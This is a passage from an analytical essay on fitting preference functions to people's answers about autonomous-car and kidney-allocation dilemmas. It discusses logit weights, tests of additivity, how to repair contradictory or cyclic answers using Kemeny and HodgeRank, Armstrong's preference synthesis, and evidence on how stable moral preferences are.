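A prior centred on zero is odd for deaths, because it treats a weight that makes killing people good as just as likely as one that makes it bad. Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, centred each person's prior on their group's average, and estimated that average together with the individual weights from the answers. They translated the Moral Machine's characters into 18 more abstract features, so that a female doctor counts as both female and a doctor. Each person has a weight for every feature, and the logit formula turns the weighted sums into choice probabilities. Each person's weights come from a normal distribution whose mean and covariance matrix are shared by the whole group.

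The covariances let the model make estimates about questions a person never answered. For instance, if people who give infants a high weight also tend to give pregnant women a high weight, a person's answer about an infant also shifts the estimate of their weight for pregnant women.

Kim and colleagues tested the model on data from 10,000 people who had completed a Moral Machine session. They drew samples of between 4 and 128 people, fitted the model to each person's first eight answers and predicted the other five. The model's accuracy rose with the size of the sample. A version that estimated each person's weights separately did not improve with larger samples, because it did not use other people's answers. The full model also did better than versions that gave everyone the same weights. In a separate analysis of 1,727 American respondents, people took longer over dilemmas where the model's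 prediction was close to 50 per cent, which is some evidence that choices feel harder when the scores are closer together.

The comparison does not test additivity, because all the models add up weights. The versions with shared weights did better when they used abstract features instead of one weight per character, even though this is more restrictive. That is a reason to use strong assumptions when data are scarce, but it gives little evidence about whether they are true. *Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning* (Wiedeman, Wang and Kruger, 2020) later compared the hierarchical approach with a neural network on simulated respondents. The network predicted better when the simulated respondents did not fit the Bayesian model's assumptions.

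For the respondent with four answers, a group prior would replace the arbitrary zero with a more sensible value. If the prior were concentrated around the weights of the crowd that answered the first three dilemmas, the function would swerve for two adults against one child, largely because other people tend to favor that choice. It is debatable whether that counts as her preference.

### An ethical goal function from 89 people

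Gros and colleagues published another logit fit in December 2025. They call the fitted formula, which scores the possible outcomes of a car's actions, an ethical goal function. Its additive form comes from *A methodology for ethical decision-making in automated vehicles* (Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues, 2025). In that study, 100 participants rated how relevant various attributes were in traffic scenarios and could suggest others. The later experiment used the five attributes that had consistently ranked highest, plus environmental harm, which participants had suggested.

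The 89 participants came from a Dutch campus. The paper's abstract calls them students, but only 78 per cent gave "student" as their occupation, and the rest included PhD students in full-time employment. Two failed the checks for attention and for choosing an option that was better in every respect, which left 87 people with 24 answers each, or 2,088 in total. The researchers used design software to generate 30 choice tasks to make the estimated weights as precise as possible, and each person saw a random selection of these tasks.

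No task mixed severe and mild physical harm, because Gros and colleagues expected that people would then just avoid the severe harm and ignore everything else. In 12 of the 30 tasks, both actions led to a severe injury or a death, and in the other 18, both led to a minor injury or none. They fitted a separate model to each kind of task. The numbers in the table are utilities, so a higher number means a more acceptable outcome.

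| Attribute and its levels, in order | Severe harm | Mild or no harm |
|---|---|---|
| Physical harm: none, minor injury, severe injury, death | not used, not used, 0.45, −0.70 | 1.09, −0.03, not used, not used |
| Psychological harm: none, low, moderate, severe trauma | not used, not used, −0.99, −1.54 | 0.02, −0.19, −0.53, −1.99 |
| Victim's responsibility: full, partial, none, victim of external factors | 0, −1.40, −1.89, −1.47 | −0.23, −0.34, −0.72, −0.91 |
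| Victim's age: over 80, 50–70, 20–49, child | 0, −0.33, −1.77, −1.30 | −0.48, −0.29, −0.63, −0.80 |
| Car's breach of the law: none, minor, moderate, severe | 0, −1.71, −1.24, −1.87 | 0.02, −0.58, −0.65, −0.99 |
| Environmental damage: minimal, low, moderate, high | 0, 0.49, −0.41, −0.60 | −0.34, −0.32, −0.54, −1.00 |

Every action in those tasks leads to either a severe injury or a death, so only the difference of 1.15 between their two numbers can affect a choice between actions. The positive number for a severe injury therefore does not mean that people welcome one.

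Suppose one action lawfully kills a child on a crosswalk, and the other severely breaks the law and kills someone over 80 who ran into the road without looking. If everything else is equal, the first scores −1.89 − 1.30 = −3.19 and the second scores −1.87. Ignoring a small constant for which option came first, the gap of 1.32 means we should expect about 79 per cent of those who choose between the two to prefer the second.

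Some of the weights are hard to believe. In the severe tasks, a moderate breach of the law counts for less than a minor one, and killing someone aged 20 to 49 counts as worse than killing a child. The two age weights have standard errors of more than 0.6, so their order may well be due to chance. Many of the estimates are also strongly correlated. This can happen whatever the participants think, because a design with few tasks may not separate the effects of different levels. Gros and colleagues nevertheless interpret the correlations partly as links in their participants' moral thinking.

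A rule combines the two models into one function. If one action leads to mild harm and the other to severe harm, the function picks the mild one regardless of other attributes. If both fall in the same group, it compares their utilities. This gives a proper ranking, with every mild outcome above every severe one. But the rule comes from a pilot study with ten people, and the main experiment could not test it because no task paired mild harm with severe harm.

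### What 63.8 per cent means

To test the predictions, Gros and colleagues divided the answers into five parts and predicted each part with a model fitted to the other four. The average accuracy was 63.8 per cent, and the five results ranged from 57.5 to 66.6 per cent. The test left out the 72 answers in which people chose the third option, no action, so random guessing between the remaining two would be 50 per cent accurate.

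The baseline also affects how well the models seem to fit. McFadden's rho-squared measures how far a model improves on a baseline's log-likelihood, and Gros and colleagues report values of 0.43 and 0.46, which they consider strong. These match the values calculated with a baseline that gives each of the three options an equal chance, although only 3.4 per cent of answers were for no action. With a baseline that reflects how rarely people chose no action, the combined value drops from about 0.45 to about 0.26.

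The accuracy does not apply to the weights in the table either, because the researchers dropped or merged weak or highly correlated parameters before the test. This left about 14 parameters in each model instead of 23 and 25.

A bigger limitation is that the test probably doesn't show how well the method predicts choices in new dilemmas. Its five parts contain 417 or 418 answers each, which would be impossible if each participant's 24 answers were kept together, so the researchers probably split individual answers at random. In that case, the same people and the same 30 tasks appear on both sides of the split. With about 70 answers per task, a list of the majority's choice in each task might have done just as well, even though it couldn't predict choices in a new dilemma. A test of a preference function should therefore hold back whole dilemmas.

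Disagreement between the participants limits how well any single function can represent their answers. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when everyone agrees, was only 0.29. Gros and colleagues present their work as a feasibility study, and it does show that a questionnaire can be turned into a working formula, but I would not want a car to use these particular weights.

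### Testing additivity on millions of answers

Several of Gros and colleagues' participants said that a victim's responsibility mattered less to them if the victim was a child. Additive weights cannot represent this interaction between responsibility and age, and 2,088 answers are too few to look for many interactions of this kind. In *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) could look for them in 15.2 million Moral Machine decisions about which of two groups of pedestrians to save.

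The additive model has 22 weights, one for each of the 20 characters, one for swerving and one for crossing illegally. The comparison model is a neural network that could combine the same information in any way. Both were trained on 80 per cent of the answers and tested on the rest.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Swerving and illegal crossing only | 63.0% |
| Characters only | 71.9% |
| All 22 additive weights | 75.6% |
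| Additive weights plus combinations of up to three factors | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |
| Most common choice in each dilemma | 80.4% |

The last row is a generous upper limit because it is calculated from the same answers it predicts. Even so, about a fifth of decisions go against the majority, and no function that returns one choice per dilemma can predict them.

On average, the network outperforms the additive models by just 1.2 percentage points. With small samples it does worse, and in the earlier conference paper, Agrawal and colleagues found that it overtook them only above roughly 100,000 answers. Additive weights are therefore a sensible choice for a questionnaire of ordinary size.

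Some predictions are much worse than the average, however. In one dilemma from the conference paper, the car is heading for a pregnant woman crossing illegally and can swerve into a cat crossing legally. About 78 per cent of people saved the woman, but the additive model predicted 41 per cent, so a car using a function based on it would kill her. The model's penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally add up to more than the difference between its weights for the woman and the cat. People seem to apply something closer to a rule that humans come before animals.

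Recorded majorities can be just as misleading. In the larger study, 99 per cent of the 649 people who saw one dilemma apparently let the car kill four humans to save a dog and three cats. In 44 similar dilemmas, only 11 to 26 per cent chose to kill the humans. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that the 99 per cent figure is noise. The additive model was right for this dilemma, predicting about 12 per cent.

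They also tested additivity more directly. Suppose a girl is on one side and an old woman on the other. In an additive model, adding one adult woman to each side changes nothing, because the two additions cancel out. This was roughly true in the Moral Machine data unless the girl's side was crossing illegally. Then people were less willing to save her side if an adult was with her, perhaps because they don't blame a child on her own for crossing on red. A preregistered experiment with new participants mostly confirmed the pattern. The results matched the researchers' predictions in three of the four comparisons where they expected a difference and in seven of the eight where they expected none.

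That is good evidence that additive weights do not describe how people choose. It is weaker evidence against an additive preference function, which selects the wrong outcome only if the extra adults reduce the majority to below 50 per cent. A drop from 80 to 70 per cent would not change which outcome the function selects.

Agrawal and colleagues repaired the model by adding a bonus for the human side whenever a dilemma sets humans against animals. Because the bonus depends on both outcomes, an outcome no longer has one fixed score, and the choices may not form a ranking. Suppose that saving a man is worth 1, saving a criminal and a dog 1.2, and saving two dogs 1.5, with a bonus of 1 for humans against animals. The man beats the two dogs because of the bonus, but the two dogs beat the mixed pair and the mixed pair beats the man, since the bonus doesn't apply to those comparisons. The neural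 network's choices may not form a ranking either, since it takes both sides of the dilemma as input and could even score the same girl differently on the left and on the right. Combined features, such as an adult crossing on red, still allow a ranking if they are added to the outcomes themselves rather than to the comparison.

### Average effects are not weights

The best-known results from the Moral Machine resemble a list of weights. Awad and colleagues report nine "average marginal component effects", one for each factor they studied, and each is a difference between two probabilities. For age, the probability of sparing younger characters was 0.49 higher than the probability of sparing older ones, averaged over everything else that varied. The age dilemmas always set a younger group against an older one, so people spared the younger group about three times in four.

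An average effect depends on the mix of dilemmas in the questionnaire. Take the crowd with the weights ln 1.5, ln 6 and ln 21. If one adult dies either way, 60 per cent stay and 40 per cent swerve, so the effect of the lane is 0.20. Suppose instead that staying kills two adults and swerving kills one in half the dilemmas, and the reverse in the other half. People stay 20 per cent of the time when staying kills two and 90 per cent when it kills one, or 55 per cent overall, so the effect is 0.10. With three adults against one, the effect is about 0.02. The crowd minds swerving equally in all three questionnaires, but this aversion changes fewer of its choices as the difference in deaths grows.

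The effects also cannot show how people trade one factor against another. Awad and colleagues explain in their supplement that the age dilemmas have the same number of characters on both sides, matched by gender, while the dilemmas about numbers set a group against the same group with extra characters. Respondents can face a choice between a child and several old people only in the one random dilemma per session, so adding up the published effects for age and number would not show how many old people outweigh a child. A logit model fitted to the individual answers does give a figure, but it relies heavily on the assumption that the effects are additive.

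Average effects still reasonably summarize which factors mattered in that experiment, and researchers still use them as a standard. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) presents language models with up to 10,000 generated dilemmas, calculates the same nine effects for each model and measures how far they are from the human ones. Two models could score the same on this measure and still disagree about whether to kill two adults or one child.

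## What happens when answers contradict each other

The respondent contradicts herself most simply if she faces the dilemma from answer 1 again and chooses to swerve. No preference function can reproduce both choices, because it always returns the same result for the same two outcomes. The builder can ask a third time and use the majority answer. If each answer has an 80 per cent chance of matching her real preference, and her errors are independent, the majority of three answers will be right about 90 per cent of the time. Random-utility models allow for such inconsistency from the start.

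Someone who prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X gives answers that form a cycle, but each answer is to a different question. A preference function can reproduce all three answers, so they contradict each other only if we assume that preferences are transitive.

Answers can also be incompatible with additive weights even when a ranking fits them, as with the respondent who wanted the car to stay for one adult but swerve for one child. This problem is easy to miss because it appears only when the builder tries to solve for the weights.

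### A fifth answer

Suppose the original respondent answers one more question, in which one child dies if the car stays and three adults die if it swerves. She chooses swerving, so the weight c must be more than 3 + s.

Answer 4, in which she swerved into a child to save three adults, requires c to be less than 3 − s. Answers 4 and 5 can both hold only if s is negative, but answer 1 requires s to be positive. The test of equal totals confirms that no weights fit all three answers. If we count answer 1 twice and answers 4 and 5 once each, the chosen outcomes contain five dead adults, one dead child and two departures from the lane in total, and so do the rejected outcomes.

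Dropping answer 2 or 3 doesn't help, but dropping any one of the others restores consistency.

| Answer dropped | What the remaining answers imply | One child or three adults, if the car leaves its lane either way |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | s < 0, so the car swerves when one adult dies either way | open |
| 4 | c > 3 + s | the three adults die |
| 5 | c < 3 − s | the child dies |

A common repair is to delete the fewest answers needed to remove the contradiction. Here three repairs are equally small, and they lead to different conclusions about whether a child's death is worse than three adults' deaths, which is presumably what the builder wanted to learn from question 5. Finding the smallest repair can also be slow. In 1978 David Johnson and Franco Preparata showed that a geometric version of this problem is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm solves every case quickly. The search is manageable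 if the number of features is small and fixed, as it is here.

Her five answers don't fit a model with three weights, but they are consistent with each other, so it isn't obvious that any of them has to be discarded. The rule "swerve unless only one adult is in the lane" fits all five and corresponds to a ranking in which killing one adult in lane is best, all the outcomes of swerving tie for second place, and everything else ties for last. As a moral view it is dreadful, since the car would swerve into five children to spare two adults. A less extreme option is to add the combined feature from earlier, killing a child while leaving the lane. With s = ½, c = 4 and a weight of −2 for the combination, a child's death scores 4 in lane and 2½ after a swerve, and all five answers fit. Perhaps she thinks it is worse to drive straight into a child without trying to avoid it.

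The answers still contradict each other if we replace additivity with a weaker assumption. We need only assume that leaving the lane makes an outcome worse whenever the deaths are the same. Killing three adults by swerving is then better than killing a child in lane (answer 5), which is better than killing a child by swerving (the assumption), which is better than killing three adults in lane (answer 4), which is better than killing three adults by swerving (the assumption). The respondent has endorsed this assumption only for the death of one adult.

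### What a logit model does with the clash

A logit model fitted to the five answers returns weights but no sign that the answers conflict. As with the four consistent answers, an unpenalised fit has no finite optimum. The weights for an adult and a child keep growing, with the child's approaching three times the adult's, which makes answers 2 and 3 almost certain. The lane weight settles at about −0.69, which gives answers 4 and 5 a probability of two-thirds each and answer 1 one-third. The function therefore contradicts answer 1, and the car swerves when one adult dies either way. If the lane is the same on both sides, the function approaches a tie between one child and three adults.

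The function contradicts answer 1 because only that answer raises the lane weight, while answers 4 and 5 both lower it. The result therefore depends on how often the builder asked each question. If the respondent had given answer 1 three times, the lane weight would be +0.41 and the function would contradict both answers 4 and 5, although removing either one would have made the remaining answers consistent. Maximum likelihood and minimal deletion can resolve the same contradiction differently because one badly missed answer lowers the likelihood more than two narrowly missed ones.

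### A cycle in thirty answers

Now suppose that a car has three options, with outcomes X, Y and Z, and that one respondent compares each pair ten times over several months. She prefers X to Y eight times, Y to Z seven times and Z to X six times. (Ten people answering once each could produce the same numbers even if only one of them had a cycle.)

| Method | Result | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Majority for each pair | X over Y, Y over Z, Z over X | one count per pair |
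| Bradley-Terry | X first, Y and Z tied | repeated small updates, usually fast |
| Kemeny | X, then Y, then Z | NP-hard in general |
| Least squares (HodgeRank) | X first, Y and Z tied | one system of linear equations |

Following the majority's preference between each pair works when the car has only two options. With all three available, each option loses to one of the others, so there is no best one, and the choice depends on the order in which the software compares them. If it compares X and Y first, X wins but then loses to Z, so the car chooses Z. Starting with Y and Z leads to X, and starting with Z and X leads to Y. Listing the options in a different order could therefore change who dies, and the programmer probably wouldn't know it.

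The neural network that Agrawal and colleagues trained on Moral Machine answers could have the same problem, but builders can at least test for it. If a function never returns a tie, wherever there is a longer cycle there is also a cycle of three. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, cite a formula by Kendall and Smith that counts the three-way cycles. It can be written as

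n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ w(w − 1)/2

where n is the number of outcomes and w is the number of other outcomes that each one beats. For X, Y and Z, each of which beats one other, the formula gives 1. For the 70 outcomes in the example, it saves the builder from checking 54,740 triples.

A builder who wants to keep such a function could let the car choose at random. A maximal lottery sets the probabilities so that no single option beats the lottery on average. With these majorities, it selects X one time in three, Y one time in six and Z half the time, even though X comes first under every method in the table that identifies a best outcome.

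### Fitting strengths to a cycle

The Bradley-Terry model gives each outcome a single strength, so it always produces a ranking. The maximum-likelihood strengths are 1.5 for X and 1 each for Y and Z. Since every pair has the same number of answers, the order depends only on total wins, which are 12 for X and 9 each for Y and Z.

With these strengths, X should beat either of the others 60 per cent of the time, and Y and Z should split evenly. But she chose X over Y 80 per cent of the time, X over Z 40 per cent and Y over Z 70 per cent. The function would pick X over Z although she chose Z more often. The strengths alone don't show this, so a builder has to compare the predictions with the data. A standard test of fit gives a p-value of about 0.02 if her answers are independent, so the formula fits badly.

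If a respondent usually chooses X over Y and Y over Z, but chooses Z over X in six of ten trials, her answers are evidence against the Bradley-Terry formula and much weaker evidence that she has no ranking. Someone who chose X over Z 55 per cent of the time in the long run would still choose Z in at least six of ten trials about a quarter of the time. She may well have a stable ranking, with choice probabilities that don't follow the Bradley-Terry pattern.

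### The ranking that overrules the fewest answers

In 1959 John Kemeny proposed combining several rankings into one by choosing the ranking that disagrees with them on the fewest pairs. His rule works equally well for counts of pairwise answers. Of the six ways to order X, Y and Z without ties, the best is X, Y, Z, which conflicts with 11 of the 30 answers. The next best, Z, X, Y, conflicts with 13.

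*Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters* (Peters, 2026) describes an equivalent way to find the best order. The method draws an arrow from the winner of each pair to the loser, labels it with the margin, and removes all cycles by reversing the arrows with the smallest total margin. The margins here are 6, 4 and 2, so it reverses Z's win over X. The number of overruled answers, 11, is the nine minority answers plus the reversed margin of 2.

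If a builder wants a ranking but doesn't insist on weights, minimal deletion is Kemeny's rule, which is hard to compute. Peters recounts that the problem was known to be NP-hard for any even number of input rankings, four or more, but the case of three had been open for 25 years. He published a proof for three in July 2026. An OpenAI model, GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, found the first version, and he then simplified it with help from AI models.

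If a respondent compares every pair exactly once, all the margins are equal. According to *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings* (2026), the best order is then one that reverses the fewest pairs, called a Slater order. Finding one is still NP-hard. These are worst-case results, and answers with few contradictions are easier to handle. The method in *Faster Algorithms for Feedback Arc Set Tournament, Kemeny Rank Aggregation and Betweenness Tournament* (2010) searches only among orders close to a good first guess, and it has to search farther when the best ranking leaves more disagreement.

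The final ranking doesn't show whether it contradicts one answer or thousands. The ranking here is fragile, because changing two of the thirty answers would move Z from last place to first. If one answer changed from Y over Z to Z over Y, and another from X over Z to Z over X, the best order would be Z, X, Y.

### Measuring the cycle

Jiang and colleagues think a ranking should come with a "certificate of reliability". Their method, usually called HodgeRank, separates the answers into a part that scores can explain and a part made up of cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

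One way to do this starts with the lead in each pair, which is the share of answers for one outcome minus the share for the other. X leads Y by 0.6, Y leads Z by 0.4 and Z leads X by 0.2. If the leads were differences between scores, they would add up to zero on the way from X to Y to Z and back to X. They add up to 1.2. Least squares finds the scores whose differences come closest to the leads, namely 0.13 for X and −0.07 each for Y and Z. (Here a higher score is better.)

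| Pair | Lead | Difference in scores | Cyclic remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| X over Y | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Y over Z | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Z over X | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.4 |

The squared leads add up to 0.56 and the squared remainders to 0.48, so about 86 per cent of the signal is cyclic. According to Jiang and colleagues, data with a large remainder may have no reasonable overall ranking. They add that a cycle need not be an error, since even one person who judges by several criteria can give cyclic answers.

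With more outcomes, the cyclic part splits into inconsistency from triangles such as X, Y and Z, and inconsistency from longer loops that doesn't show up in any triangle in the data. The second kind can occur when the questionnaire skipped many pairs. If triangles account for most of the inconsistency, a ranking may be unreliable for outcomes ranked close together but reliable for those far apart. Jiang and colleagues illustrate this with diners who can't agree on an order for hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, or for caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly all prefer the second group to the first. Similarly, a respondent might have cyclic preferences among outcomes with one death each but still reliably prefer any of them to five deaths.

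The 86 per cent figure would be the same with ten answers per pair or ten thousand, so we can't tell from it whether the cycle is stable or due to chance. It also depends on how the builder measures a lead. Jiang and colleagues list several options, including the logarithm of the odds (log-odds), which matches the Bradley-Terry model. With log-odds, the cyclic share is 83 per cent and Z comes out slightly ahead of Y.

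The respondent's five answers about adults and children contain no loop, so a ranking or a set of scores can match all of them. Neither Kemeny's rule nor HodgeRank would therefore detect a contradiction. The answers conflict only when the builder describes the outcomes by features and assumes that the features' contributions to an outcome's score add up.

### Refusing to answer and asking again

A cautious builder could have the car act on a choice only when all three repairs of the respondent's five answers agree. The car would still swerve to save two adults instead of one. It would have no instruction in dilemmas 1, 4 and 5, which is awkward because she said exactly what she wanted in each.

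Taking the majority result of the three repairs would recover those answers, since two of the three agree with each one. But two of the three also have the car stay when one child dies either way and when three adults die either way. The majority results therefore form the four-step cycle from earlier, so the builder now has a conflict with transitivity instead of additivity.

The builder can at least use that cycle to choose the next questions. Two of its steps are answers 4 and 5. The other two are guesses that she would stay if one child died either way and if three adults died either way. Any ranking that fits all five answers must have her swerve in at least one of these cases. If she says she would, the builder should keep her answers and add a feature. If she says she would stay in both, her answers form a cycle, and the builder can show her the four steps and ask which one she wants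 to take back.

A respondent who is shown a cycle in her answers might take one back only to look consistent, and the builder can't easily tell that from a change of mind. The builder can avoid some of this by asking more about the pair with the narrowest majority, without pointing out the cycle. For X, Y and Z, ten more comparisons of Z with X would help more than ten more of X with Y, because the cycle depends on the six-to-four majority between Z and X.

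### Weighing preferences against each other

Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wanted a procedure that would always turn one person's contradictory preferences into a single utility function for an AI. In *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong*, a 2019 Future of Life Institute podcast interview, he says the procedure starts from partial preferences. These are judgments within small mental models, in which a person compares a few situations and ignores the rest of the world. Armstrong means preferences in people's heads rather than in their behaviour, but answers about crashes are a reasonable stand-in for them.

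Each partial preference has a weight that reflects how strongly the person holds it. Armstrong first tried turning every partial preference into a utility function over all outcomes and adding up the functions. He explains in *Toy model piece 5 combining partial preferences* that this can leave outcomes A and B tied even when the only direct comparison between them favours A, because comparisons with other outcomes distort the total.

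He replaced the sum with a formula that is in effect weighted least squares. If a preference of weight w puts A above B, the target for the gap between their utilities is w. The formula minimises the sum of the squared differences between the gaps and their targets, each multiplied by its weight, so strong preferences count for more. For example, if A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, all with weight 1, the three gaps can't all equal 1, and the formula places A four-thirds above C.

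If we use the leads from the thirty answers as weights, Armstrong's formula puts X 0.38 above Y and Y 0.07 above Z. This order matches Kemeny's ranking and doesn't have the tie that ordinary least squares left. Armstrong's earlier version, in *Toy model piece 1 partial preferences revisited*, merged all the outcomes in a cycle into one tie. His example of a cycle was someone who thinks Australian cities get nicer as you go clockwise along the coast. Applied to X, Y and Z, that version would have discarded the eight-to-two majority along with the six-to-four one. Armstrong has since marked it as obsolete.

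The newer formula handles contradictory comparisons better than missing ones. When no chain of comparisons links two groups of outcomes, it gives both groups the same average utility. The respondent's five answers leave two such groups, because no answer links killing a child by swerving or killing three adults in lane to any of her other outcomes. With equal weights, the formula's ranking agrees with all five answers, but it also places killing a child by swerving above killing one adult by swerving, and killing three adults in lane above killing two.

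Readers raised similar worries about the earlier version. One pointed out that if one preference compares good worlds and another compares bad worlds, the two sets come out equally good on average. Another comment on *Toy model piece 1 partial preferences revisited* showed that adding near-identical copies of one outcome could reverse the order of two others. Armstrong's full procedure uses machine learning to group similar preferences and generalise them before applying the formula. In the car example, this step brings back the features, and if they are additive, answers 1, 4 and 5 conflict again.

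Armstrong says in the Future of Life Institute interview that contradictory values are relatively easy to deal with and underdefined ones are not. His later work, described in AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), is about extending a concept to situations where the model behind it breaks down. He expects weighted sums to remove most contradictions, because few human preferences are exactly opposed. That works when people can have some of each thing they want, but a car with two options can take only one, so he may underestimate how hard contradictions are to resolve in this setting.

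### Preferences about preferences

When weights alone give an unwelcome result, Armstrong lets the person's preferences about their own preferences change the weights. *Full toy model for preference learning* illustrates this with an imaginary robot that sorts red cubes and blue eggs into bins. The robot has inconsistent preferences about where the objects should go, and some odd ones about objects on a conveyor belt. It also has two higher-order preferences, that cubes and eggs should be treated alike and that only preferences involving the bins should matter. The second is stronger than the conveyor-belt preferences and reduces their weights to zero. The preference for equal treatment makes the robot's values more symmetric, but it is too weak to make them fully symmetric.

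The respondent might likewise feel that children deserve more protection than her answers give them. Answer 4 would then lose weight, and a child's death would count for more than three adults' deaths. Other higher-order preferences would be less helpful. If she decided it shouldn't matter whether the car leaves its lane, s would be zero, and answers 4 and 5 would contradict each other directly, because answer 4 requires c to be below 3 and answer 5 requires it to be above 3.

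She could instead revise her views until her preferences agree with each other and with her preferences about them, which philosophers call reflective equilibrium. Armstrong distrusts this as a goal because very simple values reach it easily. For example, if she cared only about the number of deaths, she would be consistent, but she would have to treat answers 1 and 3 as ties and reverse answer 5. He would rather have a messy result that keeps more of the person's original views.

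*Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9* doubts that people can reliably judge how to resolve conflicts among their own preferences. It argues that people often endorse principles for doing so that would be disastrous if applied, so each extra layer of such reasoning makes the result less trustworthy. It also argues that the proposal has too many hand-designed parts, and that large models with more computing power might do better. A reader replied that people would struggle to accept a model of their preferences that nobody can understand. This matters for autonomous vehicles too, because people will want to know why a car swerved.

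A comment on *A theory of human values*, another post about the project, questions whether anyone should derive a utility function from a person who doesn't want one. In a questionnaire study, the builder is usually the one who wants consistent answers. The respondent has only said what she would do in five crashes, and she may not mind that no set of weights fits her answers.

A commenter on the robot example notes that people find it hard to use a consistent scale when values differ by several orders of magnitude, and that they don't realise it. A respondent could rate a thousand deaths as only modestly worse than one without ever contradicting herself. The commenter would therefore prefer a model that learns about such errors from something other than surveys.

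## Why people's answers conflict

To choose the right repair, a builder needs to know why the respondent's answers conflict. In answer 4 she had the car swerve into one child to save three adults, and in answer 5 she had it swerve into three adults to save one child. She could have given these two answers for at least five reasons.

| Explanation | What might have happened | What the builder should do |
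|---|---|---|
| Inattention | She misread question 5 | Ask again and use the majority answer |
| Change of mind | By question 5 she had decided that children matter more | Keep answer 5 and drop answer 4 |
| A rule the weights can't express | She thinks a car should always try to avoid whoever is in front of it, unless that is only one adult | Keep both answers and change the model |
| Indecision | She couldn't choose, but the form required a click | Treat both answers as near-ties |
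| Format | She wanted an option that the question didn't offer | Change the question and ask again |

The explanations also imply different weights. If she misread question 5, a child's death counts for less than three adults' deaths. If she changed her mind, it counts for more, and if she couldn't decide, it counts for about the same.

### Asking the same question again

The most direct evidence comes from studies in which people answer the same question repeatedly. The studies described in detail here are about kidney transplants, not cars, and most of their participants were members of the public making hypothetical decisions.

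Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, showed people pairs of fictional patients and asked which patient should get the only available kidney. In the larger of their two studies, each patient had five features, such as the years of life a transplant would add and the years already spent waiting. People judged 60 pairs per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the patients and features to make these repeated pairs harder to recognise.

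Fifty-two people gave at least 300 answers. Individuals gave their own usual answer at least 99 per cent of the time on the three repeated pairs where almost everyone agreed, but only 86 to 88 per cent of the time on the three where people were divided. Only five people never changed their answer on any of the six pairs.

Those percentages overstate how consistent people are, because the measure can't fall below 50 per cent. Someone who tossed a coin for all 20 repeats would score about 59 per cent on average. The reported averages and spreads imply that a person answering the same divisive question twice would give different answers about one time in five. Researchers can't detect this inconsistency if they ask each question only once.

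Boerstler and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, which found that 8 to 20 per cent of people changed their judgment about whether someone should sacrifice some people to save others, as in the trolley problem. Boerstler and colleagues warn that these cases compare acting with doing nothing, whereas choosing which of two patients gets a kidney compares two actions. A car's choice between staying on course and swerving is closer to the trolley problem in this respect.

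### Careless answers and close calls

Carelessness doesn't seem to explain why people changed their answers, because slow answers were no more consistent than fast ones. In the larger study, stability was 93.1 per cent for all repeated questions and 92.1 per cent for answers that took at least nine seconds. On each of the divisive pairs, people also took longer when they went against their usual choice. For one pair, they averaged 13.7 seconds for unusual answers and 9.1 seconds for usual ones.

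However, the researchers had already thrown out every session in which someone failed an attention check, so their results show that attentive people change their answers but don't measure how common inattention is. In a later kidney study, 183 of 1,410 participants (13 per cent) didn't pass all the checks. Attention checks are therefore worth including, but they won't get rid of conflicting answers.

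Close calls better explain why people's answers conflict. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a logit model to each person's answers and used it to calculate the gap between the two patients' scores for that person. On the divisive pairs, people with larger gaps gave more stable answers (correlation 0.43). The number of differing features seemed to matter less, since one of the pairs with 99 per cent stability differed in all five features.

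Part of this correlation could come from the method, because the repeated answers also helped to determine each person's weights. Someone who kept switching between two outcomes would almost automatically get similar scores for them. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (*Moral Change or Noise?*, 2026) avoided this problem by estimating weights only from questions they hadn't repeated, and still found that people were less stable on pairs with similar scores.

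Random-utility models already allow a respondent to give different answers to the same dilemma, so a builder who uses one doesn't need to repair such answers. If a respondent chooses to swerve in six out of ten repeats, deleting the four minority answers would make her preference look much stronger than it is.

### Noise or a change of mind

Suppose two people answer the same dilemma ten times, and each chooses to stay five times and to swerve five times. The first person switches back and forth with no pattern, while the second chooses to stay in the first five answers and to swerve in the last five. Both have a stability of 50 per cent, but the first person seems to be answering at random and the second seems to have changed her mind. A builder should pool the first person's answers and might reasonably use only the second person's later answers.

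Keswani and colleagues looked for both patterns among 404 people who completed three to five sessions, with up to three days between sessions. The patients now had eight features. On average, people departed from their usual answer to a repeated question 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the question. The researchers also fitted a separate logit model to each person's answers in each session. The further apart two sessions were, the less their models agreed, although the relationship was weak (rank correlation of −0.12).

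The best evidence of real change in preferences comes from the 153 people who were less stable than the median in both their answers and their fitted models. For this group, a model trained on the first session made more errors as time passed. Random mistakes around fixed preferences would be just as common soon after the training session as a week later, so they wouldn't cause this increase. But respondents who became more careless with each session could produce the same trend.

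Boerstler and colleagues had also concluded that people change how they decide, but on weaker grounds. Models fitted to two sessions by the same person predicted the same choice for about 80 per cent of all possible pairs, compared with about 89 per cent for simulated respondents who followed one fixed rule perfectly. But a person with fixed weights who sometimes makes mistakes would also fall short of 89 per cent. The figure for models of two different people was only slightly lower, at 73 per cent, but it isn't fairly comparable with the 80 per cent because those models used all of each person's sessions, while the models of the same person used one session each.

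In the 404-person study, people with stable answers relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired and taking shortcuts, which would make their early answers the better guide, or they may have worked out what they cared about, which would favor the later ones. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell which explanation is right from choices alone, even over several sessions, and need to ask people for their reasons.

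### Rules that weights can't express

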